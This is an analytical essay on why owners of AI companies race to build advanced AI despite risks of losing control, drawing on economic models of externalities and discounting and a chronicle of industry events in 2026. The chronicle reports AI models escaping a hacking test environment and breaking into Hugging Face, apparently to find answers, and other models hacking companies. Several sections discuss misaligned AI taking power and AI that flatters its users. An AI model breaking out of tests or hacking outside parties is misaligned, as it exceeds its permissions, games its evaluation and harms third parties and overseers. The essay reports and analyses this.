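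Davidson also finds it hard to see how competition would disempower Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies. A few dozen people run the leading companies and the dominant states. If alignment works, they will have truthful, superintelligent advisers who can warn them where competition is heading. They also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes restraint easier to sustain. He guesses that all humans losing power despite successful alignment is ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

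If Davidson is right, the case for racing gets stronger in one respect, because a few owners would keep their power while everybody else lost theirs, as premises 1 and 4 predict. But his objection assumes that developers have solved alignment, so it gives no reassurance to an owner who expects to lose control because alignment will fail.

Davidson's confidence in the leaders is also open to question. Several heads of AI companies already say that the danger is great and near, yet they have not managed to agree on a pause. Davidson's leaders would have much better advice and better means of checking on one another, but today's failure is a reason not to assume that a small group will coordinate easily. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that AI labour will be too fast, extensive and complex for people to oversee. An owner who lets AI systems earn money without supervision has to trust that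 they still serve the owner's interests.

Davidson himself describes a scenario in which the danger might be real. About 20 companies build frontier AI, several blocs of countries compete, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt the models for customers. AI that is slightly misaligned but does not seek power brings a competitive advantage. Many customers prefer AI that flatters them to AI that tells them humanity is losing its influence, and they adopt beliefs that justify the choice. People who insist on truthful AI deploy less of it and so own a shrinking share of the economy. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, though far from certain. One reason for doubt is that the process would take years, during which millions of AI systems could work on alignment and people could respond as the problems became visible.

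Owners can hand decisions to AI without losing control of it. Davidson thinks well-aligned AI could make better decisions than selfish and incompetent humans, and so give people more influence over what happens. By the definition used here, owners who delegate everything are still in control as long as they can reliably correct or stop the AI, but they may not find out whether they still can until they try.

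### Whether anybody would honour an owner's claims

Owning valuable property has not always kept an elite in power. In the eighteenth century, British aristocrats owned much of the land and dominated Parliament. The Industrial Revolution made other people rich, and they eventually demanded a share of power. Most aristocrats kept their estates for generations, but they no longer ran the country. AI owners could likewise keep their shares but lose power to the AI systems that run their companies.

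But industrialization often benefited individual aristocrats even as it weakened their class. Some opened mines or invested in canals and factories, and ended up richer than their grandparents. They had little reason to hold back industry for the sake of other aristocrats. An AI owner can also profit from each step that weakens human owners as a group, which helps explain why owners might not resist their own decline.

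The history of the aristocrats offers AI owners limited reassurance about what happens to them after they lose control. The people who replaced the aristocrats owned property themselves and wanted courts that protected it, but advanced AI might have no use for human courts.

*on owning galaxies*, a post on LessWrong, criticises the belief that shares in OpenAI will one day buy moons and galaxies. The post describes property rights as entries in government databases, which matter only while someone powerful enough enforces them. The Aztecs were rich, but the Spaniards had better weapons and took their gold. A chief executive who had made a superintelligence loyal to himself would be unlikely to resign just because the board had the legal right to dismiss him. A misaligned superintelligence would be no more likely to respect that right. Even an AI that acted in the interests of all humanity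 would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it took over.

Scott Alexander, replying in the comments, thinks a superintelligent AI might go on deferring to a corporate board if today's training method still works on it. Developers already train AI to follow a written specification, which tells it to serve its users, obey the law and, in some circumstances, defer to the company. The government would probably add its own members to the board. Alexander thinks the rich people who run companies and governments would want money to keep its value, and that nobody would have time to replace the economic system during such a rapid change.

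Alexander also doubts that a chief executive could secretly take control of the AI for himself. Sam Altman, for example, would have to replace OpenAI's alignment team with very competent accomplices and retrain every important model over several months, without anybody alerting the government. Alexander notes that the last two or three alignment teams criticised Altman, left and founded competitors. One commenter replies that Stalin took over the Soviet Union largely by appointing loyal people to key positions. Another asks whether a whole company might align its AI to its own interests at everybody else's expense, which would require less secrecy within the company.

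In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander considers whether well-aligned AI might level out differences in wealth. He is not optimistic, because companies would have to tell their AI to use its own moral judgment.

Even in Alexander's scenario, most shareholders would have a weak claim. The AI would answer to the board and to the people who write its specification, and a typical shareholder has no influence on either. Amazon and Google, whose Anthropic shares carry almost no votes, would have to rely on the founders' goodwill or on a court that could still enforce its rulings. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that once one country has superintelligence, it no longer has an incentive to share power with the country that lost. A founder who controlled superintelligence would have equally little reason to share it with investors.

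In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi gives a more hopeful reason to expect that property will survive. He argues that taking other people's property is unattractive even when it is easy, because everyone fears that they may be next if expropriation becomes normal. He proposes giving AI systems property rights, so that they have a stake in the legal system and more to lose from a revolt. Filan (2026), in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, notes that Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to leading AI developers. Mechanize therefore has an interest in faster AI development, though that does not make Assadi's argument wrong.

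*On owning galaxies* accepts that AI systems might find it useful to respect one another's property but sees no reason for them to respect ours. People ignore the marks dogs leave on trees to claim territory, and the Spaniards could take Aztec gold and still honour contracts among themselves. Fear of being dispossessed next therefore protects only those whom the strong cannot easily treat as a separate group. Assadi's proposal would work best if people and AI systems already depended on the same courts and contracts before AI became powerful enough to do without them.

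### A power that nobody could hold

Aguirre argues that no human would gain from winning the race. He says the racers equate intelligence with power and assume that AI, like earlier technologies, makes its owner more powerful. He thinks they are wrong because no human institution could reliably control superintelligence. In the title of a later essay, he writes that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it".

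He argues that engineers grow an AI system through training instead of designing it part by part, and that they know no method that would make it truly care about what people want. Like a human psychopath, it might know how it should behave but behave that way only while it suited it. Whatever its goals, it could usually pursue them better if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off. Even an AI that only gave advice could end up in charge, because an owner who could not follow its reasoning could not tell whether it could argue just as persuasively for the opposite decision. This is a problem for Davidson's truthful advisers too, since the leaders would need some way to know that the advice was true.

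Aguirre adds that even an owner who kept control of the AI would risk attack by other states.

Aguirre's conclusion is stronger than his evidence. He concedes that a completely obedient AI is conceivable and says only that nobody knows how to make one, which supports a low but not zero chance of control. Rendall and colleagues are more cautious, quoting a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking by misaligned AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

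### What a racing owner still has to believe

The argument for racing works only if there is some chance, however low, that people will keep control of advanced AI. In the decision rule, the gain from racing is proportional to that chance, so if the chance is zero, the gain is zero too. An owner who is certain to lose control by racing should stop if stopping leaves any hope of keeping it. If control is certain to be lost either way, the prize of long-term ownership gives no reason to choose one over the other.

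A small chance of control may not be enough either, because the winner also has to keep its lead and have somebody honour its claim. In the first worked example, racing could add up to 13 percentage points to the risk of losing control before stopping became the better choice. Suppose the winner has a 40% chance of keeping its lead and then a 50% chance that anyone honours its claim. If failing at either leaves the owner no better off than if a rival had won, the limit falls below 4 points. These percentages are invented, but each extra condition lowers the expected value of winning without making loss of control any less bad.

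An owner who wins the race safely could still lose control later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the first AGI may be safe but a later, more powerful system may not be, and that somebody may misuse the AI years after its creation. If the owner had only a 2% chance of losing control each year, the chance of still being in control after 50 years would be 36%.

Aguirre thinks racers can change their minds once they see that nobody can win. He cites the end of the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union recognised that nuclear winter would make even an unanswered attack disastrous for the attacker. Major agreements to reduce their arsenals followed, although improving relations between the two governments also helped. Owners who came to share Aguirre's view of superintelligence would likewise lose the reason for racing that premise 1 gives them.

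Owners could still have other reasons to race. Someone who sees advanced AI as humanity's rightful heir, much as parents see their children, may want to build it without expecting to direct it. An owner may also care mainly about the years before control is lost. If the loss seems certain whatever the owner does, even a modest gain in those years makes racing the better choice, unless racing brings the loss so much sooner that the owner has too little time to enjoy the gain.

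## Short-term gains for owners, long-term risk for everyone else

The years before humans lose control are worth far more to owners than to other people. Owners get profits, a rising share price and power over the technology as soon as the AI works. Other people get a better chatbot and perhaps better medical care, but they may also lose their jobs.

| | Gains while humans direct AI | Risks in the same years | Position later, if somebody keeps control |
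|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | Pay or shares, and power over the company | Dismissal, or defeat by a rival | A few may direct the AI, and the rest depend on those who do |
| Shareholders | Profits and a rising share price | Losing what they invested | A claim on what AI produces, if anyone enforces it |
| Employees with equity | High pay and shares | Losing their jobs to the AI they built | The same claim, usually smaller |
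| Non-owners | Cheaper services, better medicine | Lower wages or no work | Whatever owners or governments give them |

If nobody keeps control of advanced AI, all four groups suffer the same disaster. Shareholders can sell their shares before then and spend the money in the good years. The buyer gets the later profits, but the seller still suffers the disaster.

### Losing the power to bargain

People who don't own AI can do badly even if it never escapes human control. Governments and companies have practical reasons to look after people whose work they need. A state that taxes wages gets back some of the cost of a school when the pupils start earning, and a company that depends on its engineers has to pay them well. If AI does the work instead, those reasons weaken. Some writers call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse seen in many countries rich in oil or minerals.

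*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, compares a state that lives on revenue from AI capital to one that lives on oil. It gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and says most of their citizens live in abject poverty. Oman is a weak example because its government spent oil money on public services, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea had a similar resource income per head, but a small circle around the president kept most of it, and infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. Oil revenue lets rulers neglect their people but doesn't force them to. Some Gulf monarchs built welfare states because they feared revolts, and Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil.

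Much therefore depends on whether non-owners could still vote their rulers out or threaten them. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that industrial countries built their welfare states to prevent socialist revolution. Once AI and robots can produce goods and fight wars, an elite would need the population less and fear it less. It would have a reason to cut public education and no reason to support a basic income. Carvalho compares the population to the samurai, who lost their place in Japanese society once conscripted peasants with rifles could defeat the best swordsmen. Carvalho presents the worst version of this scenario as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) describes a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu and others in which automation and repression reinforce each other, presumably because a government loses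 less by repressing workers it does not need.

The heads of two leading AI companies expect at least the economic half of this. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the prediction by OpenAI's Sam Altman that "the price of labor will fall toward zero". Anthropic's Dario Amodei expects people to stay useful for a while by doing what they are relatively best at, but not in the long run. Non-owners outside the United States and China would be in the weakest position. Kenyans, unlike Americans, could not vote to tax Anthropic. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that AI may widen the gap in power between rich and poor countries as long as ownership stays as it is.

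The Stanford economist Charles Jones is less worried about the near future. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), he points out that a job is a bundle of tasks. If AI does most of them, people still do the rest, and their wages can stay high, as radiologists' have. Electricity and computers took about 50 years to change the economy. Jones adds that a world transformed by AI would be incredibly rich, with plenty to redistribute. That doesn't answer Carvalho's worry, because being able to afford redistribution doesn't give anyone a reason to do it. Carvalho also thinks people could lose their bargaining power early if they stop learning difficult skills.

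The intelligence curse also supports premise 4 of the owner's argument for racing, because owners will try harder to remain owners the worse they expect non-owners to fare.

### A cost that falls on other people

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people who took no part in the decision that caused it. For example, soot from a factory dirties the sheets at the laundry next door, and because the factory's owner doesn't pay to rewash them, the factory burns too much coal. AI is an unusual case because an executive whose AI escapes is in as much danger as anyone else. The executive's interests still differ from other people's, because the executive receives gains that they don't and would bear only a small part of the total harm.

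In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones starts from the value of about $10 million that American policymakers put on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, or roughly $34 trillion to 340 million Americans, which is more than the country produces in a year. An executive who adds one percentage point to the risk of human extinction therefore imposes a cost of roughly $34 trillion on Americans alone and bears only $100,000 of it.

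Rich people may put a higher value on their own lives. At a thousand times the usual figure, the added risk would cost the executive $100 million, but a 0.2% rise in the share price would offset that for a founder with a $50 billion stake. The stock market doesn't correct the problem, because investors who fear a catastrophe will pay less for shares whose profits may never arrive, but have no reason to lower the price further to account for the deaths of strangers.

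Jones concludes that AI labs "do not internalize the risks to all of us" and that society probably spends far too little on reducing them. He estimates that the United States should spend at least 1% of its output, or more than $310 billion a year, on reducing the risks of AI, according to his business school (Stanford GSB, 2026). In some of his scenarios, the figure exceeds 20%. For comparison, the country gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. The right amount depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk, which nobody knows, but large sums seem justified even if one gives no weight to future generations.

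Tan calculates how far owners' choices differ from what would be best for them jointly. In the earlier example, with a 30% chance of alignment, an investment of 10 and a loss of 200 for each state in a catastrophe, deployment pays for the leader only if the prize is above 500. Tan adds a social planner who counts both states' payoffs, and therefore counts the catastrophe twice. The planner would deploy only if the prize were above

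(10 + 2 × 0.7 × 200)/0.3 ≈ 967.

With a prize of 600, the leader can expect to gain 30 and the follower to lose 140, so together they lose 110. Even an owner that deploys only when it expects to gain would therefore deploy too early.

Tan's planner counts only the two competitors. If eight other countries would also lose 200 each, the threshold rises to 4,700. Those countries might also benefit from safe AI, which would lower the threshold. But for a prize of 500 to justify deployment, each of the eight would have to gain 525 from safe AI, more than the winner would.

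### Ownership and impatience

The gains from AI come early and the disaster, if there is one, probably comes later. How people weigh the two depends partly on their discount rate, which is how much less they value a benefit for each year they have to wait for it. Somebody with a discount rate of 10% values an income of $1 a year forever at $1/0.10 = $10. A yearly risk of losing everything has the same effect as a higher discount rate, because it makes later income less likely to arrive. With a discount rate *r* and a yearly risk *h*, a yearly income of *y* is worth *y*/(*r* + *h*).

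In an invented example, advanced AI raises an owner's yearly income from 1 to 3 and a non-owner's from 1 to 1.1. It also brings a 5% chance each year that both lose everything.

| | Value without advanced AI | Value with it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner, 10% discount rate | 10 | 20 |
| Non-owner, 10% discount rate | 10 | 7.3 |
| Owner, 2% discount rate | 50 | 43 |
| Non-owner, 2% discount rate | 50 | 16 |

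The impatient owner gains from AI and everybody else loses. Ownership and impatience thus both matter. In general, AI is worth the risk to somebody whose income it multiplies by *k* if

*h* < (*k* − 1)*r*.

The owner will accept a yearly risk of up to twice their discount rate, while the non-owner will accept only up to a tenth of theirs. If both are equally patient, the owner tolerates 20 times as much risk. The non-owner would need a discount rate above 50% to want AI at a 5% yearly risk.

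*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites two estimates of how impatient people are. In experiments, adults discount the future at about 33% a year on average, though the estimates vary widely. Models of whole economies usually use about 5%. By the rule above, the owner would accept a yearly risk of up to 66% at the first rate and 10% at the second.

Growiec and Prettner argue that the risk of extinction makes people impatient. In their model, each person has a yearly chance *m* of dying, and humanity has a yearly chance *M* of going extinct. A selfish person discounts the future at roughly *m* + *M*, since it makes no difference to them whether they die alone or with everyone else. Someone who cares as much about their descendants as about themselves can ignore *m* in a stable population, because children replace the people who die, but they still have to count *M*, because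 extinction leaves no descendants. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the more likely people think extinction is, the less reason they have to invest in preventing it.

In the example, cutting the yearly risk from 5% to 4% raises the value of the future by 7.1 for the owner with the 2% discount rate. If the risk starts at 20%, cutting it to 19% adds only 0.6, because the owner probably won't be around for long anyway, but eliminating it would add 136. Growiec and Prettner allow for this exception, noting that people who believe a measure will work can lower their estimate of the danger and become more patient. A pessimistic owner may therefore see little value in one more safety team but great value in a halt that everybody observes.

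In an earlier paper, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the same two economists find that a planner acting for everybody would give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid even a very small long-run risk of extinction, especially if the planner is patient. But making individual owners more patient would not be enough to stop a race because, as Tan notes, the harm from a shared catastrophe cancels out when an owner chooses between leading and following, whatever the owner's discount rate.

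### Money and longer life

The example assumes that tripling somebody's income makes their life three times as good, which greatly overstates the benefit of money. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in it. The benefit of extra income depends on a person's risk aversion. With a risk aversion of 1, each doubling of income improves life by the same amount, without limit. With 2 or more, each doubling adds less than the one before, and well-being cannot rise above a ceiling, however large the income.

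With a risk aversion of 2, tripling an average income makes a year of the owner's life only 11% better, and a 10% rise makes a year of the non-owner's life 1.5% better. At a 10% discount rate, the owner should then accept a yearly risk of at most 1.1%, and the non-owner at most 0.15%. The 5% risk is too high for both, although the owner's limit is about seven times the non-owner's.

Jones asks what one-time risk of killing everybody would be worth taking for AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. In some cases the AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would double life expectancy to 200 years. The middle column uses the same formula for people who get the lower death rate but none of the extra growth.

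| Risk aversion | Faster growth only | Half the death rate only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 28% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 26% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 25% | 27% |

For people with a risk aversion of 2 or more, nearly all of AI's benefit is medical. This weakens the claim that AI's risks outweigh its benefits for non-owners, because a cure for cancer is easier to share than control of a company. Owners and non-owners would accept almost the same risk if everybody got the medicine, but non-owners with little extra income would have almost no reason to accept any risk if only the rich got it.

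Jones treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and they would set lower limits on acceptable risk. Jones also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer.

The calculations make the behaviour of rich owners harder to explain. Jones points out that the rich should be much less willing than the poor to gamble on higher living standards, because they have less to gain. With a risk aversion of 2, somebody who consumes the American average values a year of life at 6 times their yearly consumption, but somebody who consumes ten times the average values it at 69 times theirs. Greed alone is therefore a weak explanation for why a billionaire would gamble with extinction. Jones suggests that entrepreneurs may not be very risk averse, may care more about power than consumption,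 or may think the danger will be the same whether or not they race.

### People alive now and future generations

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues for accepting a high risk in exchange for longer life. He counts only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching it would then increase life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the risk that it kills everyone, which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33%.

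The 97% is a break-even point, not a risk that Bostrom recommends taking. The calculation compares launching immediately with never launching, and it assumes that a 1,400-year life is 35 times as good as a 40-year one. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, though that assumption makes it an even bet.

When Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time, the best delay is usually a few years at most. It is longer when the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. A higher discount rate usually favours waiting, because the centuries of extra life are far in the future and the danger is near. But if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, a higher discount rate can favour an earlier launch. In the example above, by contrast, the gains come first, so a higher discount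 rate always makes AI more attractive.

For many cases, Bostrom recommends developing the capability quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment. Safety would improve fastest during the pause because researchers could study the actual system. But a company with rivals close behind would find it hard to pause just when the prize was within reach.

Bostrom leaves future generations out of this analysis. In his paper on openness, he wrote that the verdict on long-term effects may depend on whether the aim is to benefit the present generation or to give future people equal weight. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also notes that it omits other important factors. *a simple model of agi deployment risk* makes a related point about owners, finding that selfish actors who value their own survival should take riskier gambles than would be rational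 for humanity. Making AI safer may therefore not always reduce total risk, because it could persuade such actors to deploy sooner.

Caring about future people can also favour taking more risk, however. Jones finds that if AI brings unlimited wealth but no medical progress, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the future gets more weight. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because every later generation would live longer. That result assumes the only choice is between taking the risk now and never having the medicine. If a few years' delay could make AI much safer, future generations would get the same longer lives at a lower risk, and they would lose very little from the short wait.

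Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should prefer an earlier launch of advanced AI, since they have less to lose and may not live to see a later one. Most of these people are non-owners, so caution isn't in every non-owner's interest. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, finds Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances, even though at 58 he has more to lose from waiting than a young adult does. He worries about AI killing him before he reaches 65.

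### What non-owners might get in return

The strongest argument that AI will benefit people who don't own it is that earlier technologies usually did in the end. In 2017 Bostrom noted that industrialisation imposed great burdens on many people at first, but later brought large gains in health, nutrition and life expectancy. He expected AI to do more good than harm in the short and medium term. For example, road accidents were killing about 1.2 million people a year, and AI-driven vehicles could eventually prevent most of those deaths.

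Cheaper services benefit non-owners even if their wages don't rise, so the non-owner's gain of 10% in the example may be too low. To make up for a 5% yearly risk of losing everything, the non-owner's standard of living would have to rise by 50% at a 10% discount rate, or by 250% at a 2% rate. Gains of that size are possible if AI is as powerful as its makers expect, but cheaper software and legal advice alone are unlikely to provide them.

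Many non-owners also hold shares in AI companies through their pensions. If 3% of a teacher's pension fund is in AI companies and those shares triple, the pension grows by 6%. A fund that follows the whole stock market may have much more in companies that profit from AI. If it had 30% in them and their shares tripled, the pension would grow by 60%. But the teacher would receive most of that gain at retirement, when a disaster might already have happened, and people without pensions would get nothing.

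Non-owners may not expect AI to affect them much. Carvalho cites a 2023 report by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, on what people expected from AI over the next 20 years. It found that 62% expected a major impact on the workforce, but only 28% expected one on their own job. Only 2% expected no impact on the workforce, while 19% expected none on their own job. Carvalho sees this as wishful thinking. The answers could also be consistent, since AI could transform a quarter of all jobs, which would be a major impact, and leave the rest much as they were. But AI has advanced a lot since 2023, and workers who felt safe then may feel differently now.

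Employees with equity know more about the danger and have more to gain from ignoring it. In July 2026, hundreds of AI company employees signed the call for a slowdown, even though a slowdown could have cost those with shares a lot of money.

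## What AI company leaders say and do, and how people play race games

OpenAI's founders used the argument for racing before the company existed. Their emails became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". This is premise 2, with Google as the rival. Altman suggested a Manhattan Project for AI whose results would belong to the world through a non-profit, and he promised to support all regulation.

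By September 2017 OpenAI's founders were afraid of one another. Ilya Sutskever, a scientist among them, wrote to Musk and Altman that the proposed company structure could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They had wanted to stop Demis Hassabis of Google from creating an AGI dictatorship, so Sutskever thought they shouldn't let Musk become a dictator if he chose. He also asked Altman why he cared so much about the title of chief executive. Musk replied that he would stop funding them unless they committed to remaining a non-profit. He left the board in 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

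These emails are good evidence of motive because the writers were not addressing the public. They feared an AI controlled by someone else, either Google or Musk. A founder who distrusts the others can also start another company, as the OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic did in 2021 and Musk did later. If Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are right that extra competitors make a race more dangerous, fear of one bad owner has helped produce the danger they all now describe.

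In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI publicly gave another reason for going ahead. It thought the benefits of AGI would be so great that stopping it forever was neither possible nor desirable.

### From the break-ins of July to the pleas of November

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models, one unreleased, on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. The models found an unknown flaw in the test software, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to look for the answers. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* gives these details from OpenAI's account. OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July, a week after Hugging Face detected it.

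KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar disclosures that soon followed from other companies. On 30 July Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. On 5 August Meta reported a break-in by its Muse model. In September Google disclosed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, but only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

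On 28 July, between the first two announcements, AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 of them eventually signed. They wrote that companies and countries were under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing that automation. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. In a personal comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI described a deadly race in which no actor was willing to stop unilaterally.

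The signatories wanted a way to slow AI development but disagreed on whether to use it. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking. OpenAI officially responded that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

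That point seemed much closer by 6 September, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *An Alien Mind* (2026). He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate*). He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become more common until the companies had shared standards. He said OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" but believed broader interventions were required. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces these passages in a commentary also called *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

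Pachocki also wrote that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics, but prioritized automating alignment research because it expected AI to begin improving itself soon. Mowshowitz objects that AI that can do alignment research can do much the same for capabilities, which would mean that OpenAI is speeding up the danger it is preparing for.

Two days later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast quantities of data. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and gave his view of why people who fear AI keep building it. In posts reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote that many at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake. People at Anthropic understood it well, he wrote, but "they believe no one else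 will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves".

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its alignment methods for weaknesses, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, although he thought the risk from current models was low. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. People had left AI companies with such warnings before, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, points out that this time important staff who stayed endorsed the warning.

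In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a more capable swarm of misaligned agents might do. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then negotiate with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Amodei thought coordinated pacing would gain time without the companies losing their commercial advantage or the United States losing its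 lead.

The Hugging Face break-in is a small test of Tan's prediction that warning shots would barely affect the competitors. Amodei says it helped change his mind, and Coxon thought it had made agreements between American companies more viable. These reactions don't contradict Tan's mathematics, because the companies learned that their models were harder to align than they had thought, not just that a disaster would do more harm.

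Altman agreed with Amodei within hours and said OpenAI would adopt the evaluators too. Two days later he warned against humanity losing control of the future to AI, and against one person or company using a very powerful AI "to impress their worldview onto everyone else", as The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* quotes him. Hassabis supported the direction of the proposal. Musk replied "Dario is right", but later said that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

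Other owners were unpersuaded. According to a Cyprus Mail chronicle of that month, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote that each lab should set its own pace, since it would be liable for any harm its models caused. But liability gives a lab little reason to prevent a disaster that would leave nobody to bring a lawsuit. President Trump said that there was "a sick conspiracy" against AI and that a slowdown would only benefit China. At the end of September, the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to police themselves.

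AI company leaders made their next appeal on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Amodei asked Congress for independent audits, a government power to block dangerous models, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, they wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every leading lab should be willing to commit to the same. Hassabis endorsed a British proposal for a global pact on human control. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies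 can afford to follow but start-ups cannot.

### What the companies did in the same months

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September, three days before Pachocki's essay. Brockman announced "the AGI era" at a press conference, moments after the company admitted that it was finding its systems harder to monitor. On the day the essay appeared, OpenAI reported that its AI agents did 3.1 days of work for every day a human worked (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). Two days later, it revealed that an unreleased model stronger than Astra had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

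The companies also kept raising money to build faster. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that xAI had raised $20 billion and that Anthropic was preparing its share sale when Amodei published his first essay. In September, OpenAI was considering a funding round that would double its valuation to $1.5 trillion. According to Cyprus Mail, Anthropic and OpenAI released models so quickly partly because both wanted to sell shares on the stock market.

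But they did slow down a little. OpenAI halted the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). It also suspended a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Brockman in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. On 28 September it stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. OpenAI has since said that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month, even though this hurt its competitive position and it didn't know whether other labs were following comparable standards.

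*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the 30 November essay by Anthropic's chief executive, describes slowdowns at the company. Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if safety work had not progressed enough by then. It also paused the general release of new advanced models and decided to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Until the pause, Anthropic had continued to release models, including updates to its best ones.

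Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is less impressive given how fast Anthropic works. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks and then resumed at the doubled speed, Anthropic would achieve in one year what would have taken 92 weeks at the old speed.

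We can learn more about competition from the 14-day wait. Anthropic waits 14 days on its own, but asks Congress to make everyone wait 60 to 90. An owner in a stag hunt would behave like this, waiting a short time alone and offering to wait four to six times as long if the others must do the same. However, a company that wanted rules only for show could make the same offer, since it commits the company to nothing until Congress acts.

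### Which explanation the record fits

Five explanations for the leaders' conduct lead to different expectations about rules, pauses and rivals.

| Explanation | Response to common rules | Response to pausing alone | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of becoming a non-owner | Support, if the risk looks high | Pause only while the lead is safe | Letting a careful rival win |
| Profit | Oppose, unless the rules hurt rivals more | Pause only if it pays | Giving up large sales |
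| Belief in net benefit | Accept a short delay | Few objections, since rivals will deliver the benefits | Hurrying to beat a rival by weeks |
| Custodial claim | Support | Refuse while rivals look less careful | Racing against a rival that is just as careful |
| Publicity | Support loudly | Announce pauses that cost little | Voicing the same fears in private |

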